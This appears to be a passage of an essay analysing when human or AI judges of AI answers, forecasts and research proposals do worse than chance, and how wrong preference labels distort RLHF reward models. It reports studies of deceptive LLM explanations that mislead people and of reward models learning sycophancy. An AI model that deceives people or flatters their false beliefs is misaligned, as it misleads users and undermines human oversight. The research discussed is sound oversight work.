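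People can meet this standard when the AI is weak enough. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and an AI that was right 60% of the time. With explanations from a language model, participants agreed with the AI in 89.2% of the cases where it was right and chose the correct answer in 47.5% of the cases where it was wrong. Overall, they were right 72.5% of the time, well above the AI's score. LSAT questions have more than two options, so some people may have rejected a wrong answer and then chosen another wrong one. Participants therefore rejected at least 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, which puts J at +0.37 or higher, although their accuracy on those questions was below 50%.

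### Arguments on both sides

If people accept wrong answers because they see only arguments for them, seeing arguments against them should help. Si and colleagues tested this by showing another group two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had originally got wrong. It fell from 87% to 73% on the claims ChatGPT had got right, since people no longer had a verdict they could adopt. Overall, J rose to +0.29.

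Some of that improvement came about because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the side it was given, so readers could see which side was weaker. In about a quarter of the written explanations for their decisions, people said that both arguments supported the same answer. A more capable model would be less likely to reveal the answer this way.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared more kinds of explanation. High-school graduates judged answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an argument, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it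 produces while working towards an answer), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments both for and against it.

| What people saw | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Si and colleagues** | | | |
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | +0.10 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 65% | +0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | +0.29 |
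| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | +0.33 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | +0.30 |
| **Palod and colleagues** | | | |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | +0.06 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | +0.16 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | +0.15 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | +0.21 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | +0.21 |

(In Si and colleagues' experiment, only the two groups with an explanation saw ChatGPT's verdict. For the other three, "accepted" means that people reached the same verdict themselves.)

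Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Several earlier studies, listed in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), also found that explanations increased agreement with AI answers regardless of correctness. The figures for one-sided arguments fit Palod and colleagues' conclusion fairly well, since people accepted more of both the correct and the wrong answers. The figures for reasoning traces do not fit it, since people accepted many more correct answers when they saw the trace than when they saw only the answer, but about the same share of wrong ones. Their J with the trace was also the same as with two-sided arguments.

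Two-sided arguments differed from traces in making people more sceptical of all answers, correct or wrong, which helps if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one. But each group had only 25 people, and each J has a margin of error of at least ±0.13, so the results are too imprecise to rank the five conditions reliably.

It does offer some evidence about how traces affect people's willingness to accept an answer. When people found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. People's sense that they had followed the reasoning seems to have been a poor guide to whether the answer was correct.

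In Si and colleagues' experiment, people achieved the highest J when they read Wikipedia passages with no explanation. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for ChatGPT's explanation. Outside an experiment, many people would not take that time. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people look at the evidence behind the sources an AI system cites. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that passages and explanations both made checking faster than working from a full document, with no overall loss of accuracy. But when the AI's answer was a list or a summary, people with an explanation relied on the answer more, perhaps because it was hard to check.

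### Deceptive explanations

In all of these experiments the AI's wrong answers were honest mistakes. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested deliberately misleading ones. Their 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then saw an AI's verdict on each and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only a label saying that the headline was true or false, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. Everyone received a mixture of correct and wrong verdicts. The paper's regression implies these average final ratings:

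| What the AI provided | True headlines | False headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 3.62 | 1.68 | +1.94 |
| Correct label and honest explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 | +2.16 |
| Wrong label | 2.61 | 2.39 | +0.22 |
| Wrong label and deceptive explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 | −0.28 |

When people saw a wrong label alone, they still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones, but when a deceptive explanation came with it, they rated false headlines slightly higher. The gap was much larger in a parallel experiment on trivia, where a wrong label alone led people to rate false statements higher than true ones by about one point. Adding an explanation made no clear difference there. People may have known less about the trivia than about the news, and so had less reason to doubt the label.

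These people followed the AI further when it was right than when it was wrong. When the AI explained why a headline was true, they rated the headline 3.77 on average if the AI was right and 2.64 if it was wrong. When it explained why a headline was false, they rated the headline 1.61 if the AI was right and 2.36 if it was wrong. They still fell below chance in the bottom row, rating false headlines higher than true ones, because the AI was wrong about every headline in that row.

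In Si and colleagues' study, people were right 87% of the time when the AI's explanation was correct and 35% of the time when it was wrong. These rates suggest that people's overall accuracy would fall below 50% if the AI were right on fewer than about 29% of the claims. An AI with a good overall record could still be that unreliable on one kind of question, and people who trusted it because of its record would then do worse than random on those questions.

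People are worse than random at judging the AI's answers only if they accept wrong answers more often than correct ones. Si and colleagues' participants caught 35% of the wrong verdicts, so they would have had to accept fewer than 65% of the correct ones. Danry and colleagues report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did. This doesn't necessarily mean that the deceptive explanations were more convincing, because honest explanations often supported what people already believed and so had less room to change their ratings.

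A false conclusion is also harder to defend without a flaw that somebody might notice. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were about a third of a point less effective when their reasoning did not support the conclusion. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who correctly rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. Training an AI to win people's approval could remove this kind of flaw.

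## Do forecasts and judgements of research ideas point the wrong way?

A forecast or research proposal is harder to check than an explanation that contradicts itself, because the forecast's outcome isn't known yet and a bad proposal can be consistent. Judges have to rely on what seems plausible, and on some questions about the state of the world this leads people to do worse than guessing. Experts who forecast politics or rate research ideas mostly score near chance, though a few results appear to be worse than chance.

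### Global trends and political forecasts

In 2017, Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that campaigns against misconceptions about global development, put 12 questions to nearly 12,000 people in 14 countries. Each question had three possible answers, so someone guessing at random would get 4 right on average, but people got about 2. Only 7% knew that the share of the world's population living in extreme poverty had almost halved in 20 years.

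Someone who picks one answer out of three approves that answer and rejects the other two. If *a* is the share of questions people get right, they approve a share *a* of the correct answers and (1 − *a*)/2 of the wrong ones, so:

J = *a* − (1 − *a*)/2 = (3*a* − 1)/2

Getting two of the 12 questions right gives a J of −0.25, and the poverty question alone gives −0.40. People who knew nothing would have a J of zero, so the public must have believed something that led it away from the right answers. Hans Rosling, who co-founded Gapminder, thought it was the belief that the world is getting worse. Most of the 12 right answers were hopeful. On another question, whether climate experts expect the world to get warmer, 86% were right (J = +0.79). Pessimism would have helped people answer that question correctly, but so would following the news.

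Gapminder's results show that people do worse than random on one kind of question, those about slow improvements in human welfare. Because Gapminder looks for misconceptions, the results don't show how people would do on a random set of facts.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found that experts' forecasts were overconfident but pointed the right way. People often cite the book alongside Gapminder because both compare people with chimpanzees choosing at random, but the results are different. Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over some two decades, most of them about whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. The experts gave a probability for each outcome. They did worse than a chimp that gives every outcome the same probability on calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time), but better on discrimination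 (whether events that happen get higher probabilities than events that don't). Events they called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, while events they called certain happened a little under 75% of the time.

Some of Tetlock's experts, those who explained everything through one big idea, scored worse than the chimp overall on long-range forecasts. Even that need not be a reversal, because overconfidence can also make an informative judge look worse than random. Forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster always puts 95% on one of two outcomes and is right 60% of the time. The average score is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%, even though the forecaster has a J of +0.20.

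### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

From February to June 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), but the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning experts 38%.

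The developers' average estimate had the wrong sign, even at the favourable end of the interval. But this is only one question, and calculating J requires several questions with different true answers. The developers might have known quite well which tasks AI helped with most, but overestimated its help on all of them by about 40 points. That would be a response bias, like thinking every new tool saves time, and their judgements would still be useful for deciding where to use AI.

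METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The raw results now favour AI, although the intervals for both groups include zero. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers than before refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks where METR had forbidden AI. The tasks where AI might have helped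 most were therefore often missing, and METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than estimated.

So the developers' belief that AI saved them time was wrong in early 2025 but had probably become right by early 2026 because the tools had changed, even if the developers had not become better judges. The belief also affected the evidence available to test it, because the developers who were sure of it were the least willing to work without AI.

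### AI-written research ideas before and after the work

Researchers often have to choose between ideas long before they can see any results. In an earlier experiment, experts in language processing had rated ideas written by an AI system as more novel than ideas written by other experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then tested what happened when people acted on such ideas. They assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. Reviewers scored the papers without knowing whether the idea came from a person or an AI. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which analyses how research projects develop, lists the changes in score on a ten-point scale:

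| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four ratings. For effectiveness, AI ideas scored 6.00 and human ideas 4.83 beforehand, compared with 4.13 and 4.78 afterwards. The final difference is not statistically significant when the analysis treats each idea as one observation. The study therefore gives good evidence that experts overrated AI ideas relative to human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

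The way the AI system chose its ideas probably explains part of the fall. It generated about 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a pairwise tournament, so the experts saw ideas already selected for looking good on paper. If half of the variation in how good ideas look is due to real merit and half to chance, an idea that looks two points better than the average AI idea will, on average, be only one point better. This effect shrinks the winners' apparent advantage, but cannot by itself make them worse than the average of the ideas they came from. If the AI ideas really were worse than the human ones, either the AI's typical idea was worse to begin with or the ranking favoured something that made ideas less likely to work.

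A reversal between two groups' averages also gives little evidence about how good the judgements are within each group. Reviewers may have overrated AI ideas as a whole but still been fairly good at picking the better of two AI ideas, or the better of two human ones. A lab that uses such ratings to choose among ideas from a single AI system needs to know how well the ratings work within that group.

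### Predicting which of two ideas will work better

Research ideas can be compared more directly when both have been tested. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which idea in each pair had scored better on a set of benchmarks. On pairs about language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time. The paper's own system, a language model trained on 6,000 other pairs, was right 64.4% of the time.

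The experts scored 48.9%, which is close to chance and no evidence of a reversal. The score corresponds to a J of −0.02, and distinguishing it from 50% would take about 8,000 independent pairs. The full test set has only 1,585, so the experts' true accuracy on this material could be slightly above or below chance.

They failed even though the ideas gave some clue to the outcome. On the full test set, the trained system was right 77% of the time (J = +0.54). Language models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could consult the same earlier papers. The trained system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, some of them written by an AI, so some of what it learned applied beyond the published literature. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to small models,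 which it trains on results from public leaderboards.

The experts may have had fewer chances to learn from experience than it seems. Over a career, a researcher sees how a modest number of projects turn out, often years after choosing them, whereas the system was given thousands of ideas, each with its result.

### When the answer key is another person's opinion

Some proposals have no benchmark score. Ho, Liu and colleagues (*SoundnessBench*, 2026) asked 12 AI models whether the experiments in a research proposal could properly test its hypothesis. They took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the soundness scores the conference's reviewers had given the full paper, and dropped papers with middling scores or too much disagreement between reviewers. Besides a standard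 prompt, they tried a strict one that told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

| Model and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | +0.18 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | +0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | +0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | +0.39 |
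| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | +0.39 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Ho and colleagues call the models' tendency to approve unsound work an optimism bias. It is a response bias, since the models approved an even larger share of the sound proposals. The strict prompt greatly changed the average approval rate but barely changed the average J. Under that prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, so it was correct on the 42% that were unsound, but its J was zero.

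The reviewers had seen the results when they gave their scores, which may have made papers whose methods failed seem less sound. The researchers therefore asked 12 machine-learning experts to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved an average of 64.8% of the proposals these experts judged unsound.

TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals by Baig and colleagues, has no results to check its judgements against. Its 92 pairs come from collecting researchers' opinions and discarding some of them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about safety research. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

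Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time. Afterwards, the preferences of researchers who reported strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only the confident preferences where the researcher's two scores differed by at least two points. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. This produced the set with 77% agreement.

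Preferences that researchers held with medium confidence after discussion matched other people's only 42% of the time, which is more likely to be luck than a real reversal. If a share *p* of researchers prefers one proposal to another, two researchers chosen at random will agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below 50%. Expected agreement could be lower only if researchers with medium confidence tended to prefer what their colleagues rejected, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

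The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time when it could reason at length and 48% of the time when it reasoned briefly. Baig and colleagues report that it agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score of 60%, it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question.

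Eighteen pairs is a small sample, though random guessing would do that badly only 1% to 2% of the time. A plausible explanation for the low agreement is that the models partly judged proposals by how well they answered their question, which the instructions had told researchers not to focus on. The models saw the same instructions, but their written reasons suggested that the question drove 42% of their choices in these pairs, compared with 5% in the others. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' agreement on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A person who wanted an answer to the question might have preferred the models' choices.

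*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reran the benchmark with newer models, and one scored below 50%. Baig and colleagues had already tested 19 models. If 22 models all guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring 39% or lower would be about four in ten. Even a much lower score would not show whether the model or the researchers were wrong.

The 77% agreement between researchers doesn't show whether their judgements are better or worse than random either. It corresponds to a J of +0.54, which is the product of the two judges' Js if their errors are independent. If the judges are also equally good, each has a J of either +0.73 or −0.73, which means being right either 87% or 13% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would score 87% against their judgements in the first case and 13% in the second. There is no particular reason to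 think that safety researchers are wrong 87% of the time, but TASTE doesn't rule it out. Their errors are probably not independent, since they read the same papers and talk to each other. A shared habit of thought could then produce high agreement even if their judgements carried no information about which proposal is better.

The recorded discussions show that a better answer key could remove only some of the disagreement. In 17% of cases, someone had misread a proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts that an experiment might eventually settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment could settle.

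### When results arrive late or never

Judges in all these tasks have to rely on plausibility because they decide before the outcome is known. Some proxies for the outcome are available sooner, but they have their own errors. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers by citations per month over their first 15 months, and tested whether a model could predict the order from each paper's core approach. They suspected that citation rate was a flawed measure of research quality. Citations depend partly on how good an idea sounds to other researchers, which is the judgement being tested.

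Quick results make a large difference, at least for AI systems. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. A separate coding program ran each experiment and reported the result, so the model could correct a bad guess before choosing the next experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's result with less than half the computing time (2.3 times as efficient, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37). This is consistent with the poor scores on TASTE, which tests judges without giving them results to learn from.

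Judges don't improve because they don't see results, but that alone would normally leave them near chance. To do worse than chance, they must also rely on a misleading cue. Gapminder's respondents may have got one from the news, which reports sudden disasters much more readily than slow progress. For AI-written ideas, the cue could be whatever made judges favour an idea on paper, though nobody has yet shown that it makes ideas fail.

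A research lab could have such a fault for years without noticing, because it usually tests only the ideas it approves. Suppose it considers 100 ideas, approves 40 and finds that 12 of them work. If 6 of the 60 rejected ideas would also have worked, the lab approved 12 of 18 good ideas and 28 of 82 bad ones, so J is +0.33. If 18 of the rejected ideas would have worked, J is zero. If 30 would have worked, the lab approved 12 of 42 good ideas and 28 of 58 bad ones, so J is −0.20. The lab's records would be the same in all three cases. In safety research, where a mistaken result may also go unnoticed, the lab might not know how many of the 40 worked. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* avoided the problem by assigning ideas to researchers at random instead of letting them choose, but this took more than 100 hours of expert work for each idea.

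## What does a reward model learn from labels that are wrong more often than right?

In RLHF, the judges' verdicts affect the AI system through the reward model, which can average out random errors and become more accurate than any single judge. But if the verdicts are usually wrong about a kind of response that the reward model can recognise, a model that fits them well will be wrong about that kind nearly every time.

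### Flipped labels in the Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. It treats each preference as a noisy sign of an underlying score, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

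The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Now suppose that judges prefer the better of two responses with probability *p*, and that something then flips each label with probability *e*. A label favours the better response in two cases: the judge preferred it and nothing flipped the label, or the judge preferred the worse one and something did. Adding the two probabilities gives:

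observed preference = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use this formula with a flip rate that can differ from pair to pair. With a single flip rate and *p* = 0.9, it gives these results:

| Flip rate | Labels favouring the better response | Score difference the reward model learns | J of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
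| 0 | 90% | +2.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.2 | 74% | +1.05 | +0.48 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 42% | −0.32 | −0.16 |

When 20% of the labels are flipped, the reward model still scores the better response higher, but by only about half the correct margin. At 50%, the labels contain no information about which response is better, and at 60% the reward model scores the worse one higher.

Collecting more labels helps in the second row of the table but does harm in the last. With 100 labels and a flip rate of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for the score difference runs from −0.72 to +0.07, so a developer would still be unsure which response was better. With 10,000 labels, it runs from −0.36 to −0.28, so the developer would be confident that the worse response was better.

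### Two error rates

Judges who approve or reject single outputs may make one kind of error more often than the other. Write ρ₁ for the share of correct outputs they reject and ρ₀ for the share of wrong outputs they approve. If an output has probability *q* of being correct, they approve it with probability:

(1 − ρ₁)*q* + ρ₀(1 − *q*) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)*q*

Since 1 − ρ₁ is the share of correct outputs that judges approve, the factor in front of *q* is J. It determines how much approval rises as an output becomes more likely to be correct, and if J is negative, approval falls. Natarajan and colleagues proved in 2013 that a learning algorithm can correct for both error rates if they are known, using a formula that divides by J. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) and *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) both restate the result. The formula fails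 when J is zero because the labels then carry no information about which outputs are correct.

When judges have different error rates on correct and wrong outputs, the share of wrong labels is a poor guide to what the reward model will learn. Suppose 80% of the outputs are correct, and strict judges approve 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Their labels are wrong 58% of the time, but J, the first rate minus the second, is +0.20, so a model trained on them will still tend to score correct outputs higher. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on astronomical data, makes the point that noisy labels of this kind can teach a model the right ranking, leaving only the cut-off to find. Lenient judges who approve 90% of the correct outputs and 95% of the wrong ones would be right 73% of the time here, but their J is −0.05, and a model trained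 on their labels would learn the ranking backwards.

All of this assumes that the judges' errors depend only on whether the output is correct, but they usually also depend on its topic and how well it reads.

### When the test labels contain the same errors

Suppose that judges compare pairs of responses and are right 90% of the time on the 80% of pairs that are easy, but only 30% of the time on the rest. Overall they are right 78% of the time. Consider three reward models that a developer might end up with:

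| Reward model | Agreement with the judges' labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better response | 78% | 100% |
| Right on easy pairs, guesses on hard ones | 82% | 90% |
| Always picks what judges usually prefer | 86% | 80% |

The first model matches the judges' labels whenever the labels are right, which is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. The third matches them on 90% of the easy pairs and 70% of the hard ones, or 86% overall. Developers normally hold back some of the labels and choose the model that predicts them best. Here that test ranks the three models in reverse order. A larger test set would only make the ranking look more certain, because the first and third models differ on about 200 pairs in every 1,000, and the labels match the third on about 140 of them.

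The third model is also worse than the judges who trained it. The judges labeled 30% of the hard pairs correctly (J = −0.40), but the model gets all of them wrong (J = −1) because it always makes the choice the judges usually made. Averaging removes random errors from the easy pairs, but it also removes the occasional correct verdict from the hard ones.

A reward model can copy the judges in this way only if it can distinguish hard pairs from easy ones. If it couldn't, it would have to treat all the labels as 78% reliable, and its best policy would be to pick the better response everywhere. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. For any input, the expected training loss is an average of the loss against the right label and the loss against the wrong one, weighted by the probability of error.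 Where errors are more common than correct labels, training mostly pushes the model towards the errors. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous bad labels are is over whether the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

### How much random noise a network can tolerate

Neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The best network was still right more than 90% of the time. A network that sorted small photographs into ten categories was right 85% of the time when trained with ten randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one.

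About 89% of the labels in the digit experiment were wrong, but their J was slightly positive, at about +0.01. Each correct label came with 100 random ones, and because there are ten digits, a random label is right a tenth of the time. About 11 of every 101 labels were therefore correct, while each wrong digit appeared about 10 times, so the correct label was still the most common. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the random errors push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels all push the same way. The network needs more data when more of the labels are random. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

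They also tried errors that favoured particular wrong digits. Networks performed about as well as they did with uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. With only two options, as in a preference comparison, that limit is a flip rate of 50%.

Reward models are similarly tolerant. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that random flips hardly affected their performance until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were replaced with random ones, 0.757 when half were replaced, and 0.532, close to chance, when all were. Replacing labels at random can only bring J down to zero, so this experiment could not have produced a reversal.

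Accuracy may understate the damage even from random label noise. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. Swapping 10% lowered the reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses halved with 16% of labels swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the gap will halve at about 19% for a pair with *p* = 0.9, so the shrinkage is roughly as expected.

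Wu also found that the scores of a model trained on labels with 50% swapped had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels. Labels with a J of zero can therefore leave a reward model with a bias toward longer responses, which would make its J negative on questions where the longer answer is usually worse.

### Errors that follow a pattern

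Rolnick and colleagues let the wrong label depend on the correct digit but not on the image itself, and they say their results are about noise not designed to mislead. Human errors are often systematic, and a model that accurately predicts judges' labels must predict those errors too.

Xu and colleagues tested errors of this kind by reversing the labels on pairs that had certain features, such as the length of the responses. They then trained models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model, and tested them on labels they had left alone. These are the accuracies for Pythia-1B, a small language model:

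| Labels reversed | HH_Golden | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 68.2% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 61.8% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 55.4% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

In the HH_Golden dataset, the preferred response is usually much better than the rejected one, so a model can learn it almost perfectly. A model that also learned the pattern of reversals perfectly would score about 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% in the last four rows, and Pythia's scores are close to that. It seems to have copied nearly all of the errors, although most of the labels were right even in the last row. Larger models were not much more robust to reversed labels. On UltraFeedback, raising the share of reversed labels from 20% to 40% lowered accuracy by 7 points for Pythia-1B and by 9 points for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

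Wu's results with targeted errors support the same conclusion. When he swapped every label among the 30% of pairs with the weakest preference, the resulting model ranked 40% of pairs differently, almost as many as when he swapped half of all labels at random (44%). Swapping the 30% with the strongest preference changed only 23%. A model that learned exactly the swapped pattern would change about 30%, so the errors on close pairs seem to have spread to other pairs, while the model didn't learn some of the errors on clear pairs. Judges are most likely to err on close pairs, so the more harmful pattern is also the more realistic one. However, Wu measured damage against HH-RLHF's original labels, and his 50 participants agreed with those only 56% of the time.

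### How often real preference data is reversed

Xu and Wu each created the errors they studied. Finding such errors in existing data is harder because nobody has a full set of correct labels. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability, on five public preference datasets. It flagged between 1% and 6% of the labels in three of them, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP.

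These figures are weak evidence about reversal. A flag may mean that the label is wrong, that the model is poor, or that the two responses are equally good. The program could also miss the errors that matter here. In the earlier example, a model that had copied the judges' usual verdicts would disagree with 14% of the labels. A little over half of these would be real mistakes on easy pairs, and the rest would be correct labels on hard pairs. The wrong labels on hard pairs, another 14% of the data, would not be flagged.

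Some groups of real labels seem to be mostly wrong. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made a reward model worse, and reversing their labels made it better. *RLTHF* (2025) reports a similar gain from reversing the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that conflicted with a model's predictions. But both papers used a model to pick out the suspect labels, which would group random mistakes together just as well as systematic ones. The results don't show that annotators are wrong more often than right on any kind of question that somebody could describe in advance.

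Software can reverse labels too. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset rated by an AI model, affected which response came out as preferred in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by reading the data, months after the dataset's release. Asking annotators to explain their choices might not have exposed such a fault. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between two AI responses and were then asked to justify their choice, but in some trials the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and some praised qualities of the response they had rejected.

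The best-documented systematic error in preference data is that judges favour responses that agree with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes, even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when judges' labels would teach a reward model to favour sycophancy. They rule out noise and limited capacity as causes by assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any set of preferences. For a prompt containing a false belief, they pair each response that agrees with the belief with each response that corrects it, then average the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing response. If judges' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward favours agreement exactly when this average is positive.

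Because the average is over log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If judges choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, 54% of their verdicts are wrong. But the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response is slightly negative (−0.02), so the reward model gives corrections a higher average score. Judges who are worse than random overall can therefore still produce a reward that favours the truth on average, if their preferences are strong enough when they are right.

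Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Like the judges in the 78% example, the reward models ranked the responses correctly on most prompts and backwards on a substantial minority. The experiment doesn't show that human labels caused this, since a reward model that can't identify the correct answer may also favour the user's suggestion. But Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people prefer responses that match the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness.

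Using an AI judge with written principles does not necessarily remove the error. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model gave it a positive weight.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

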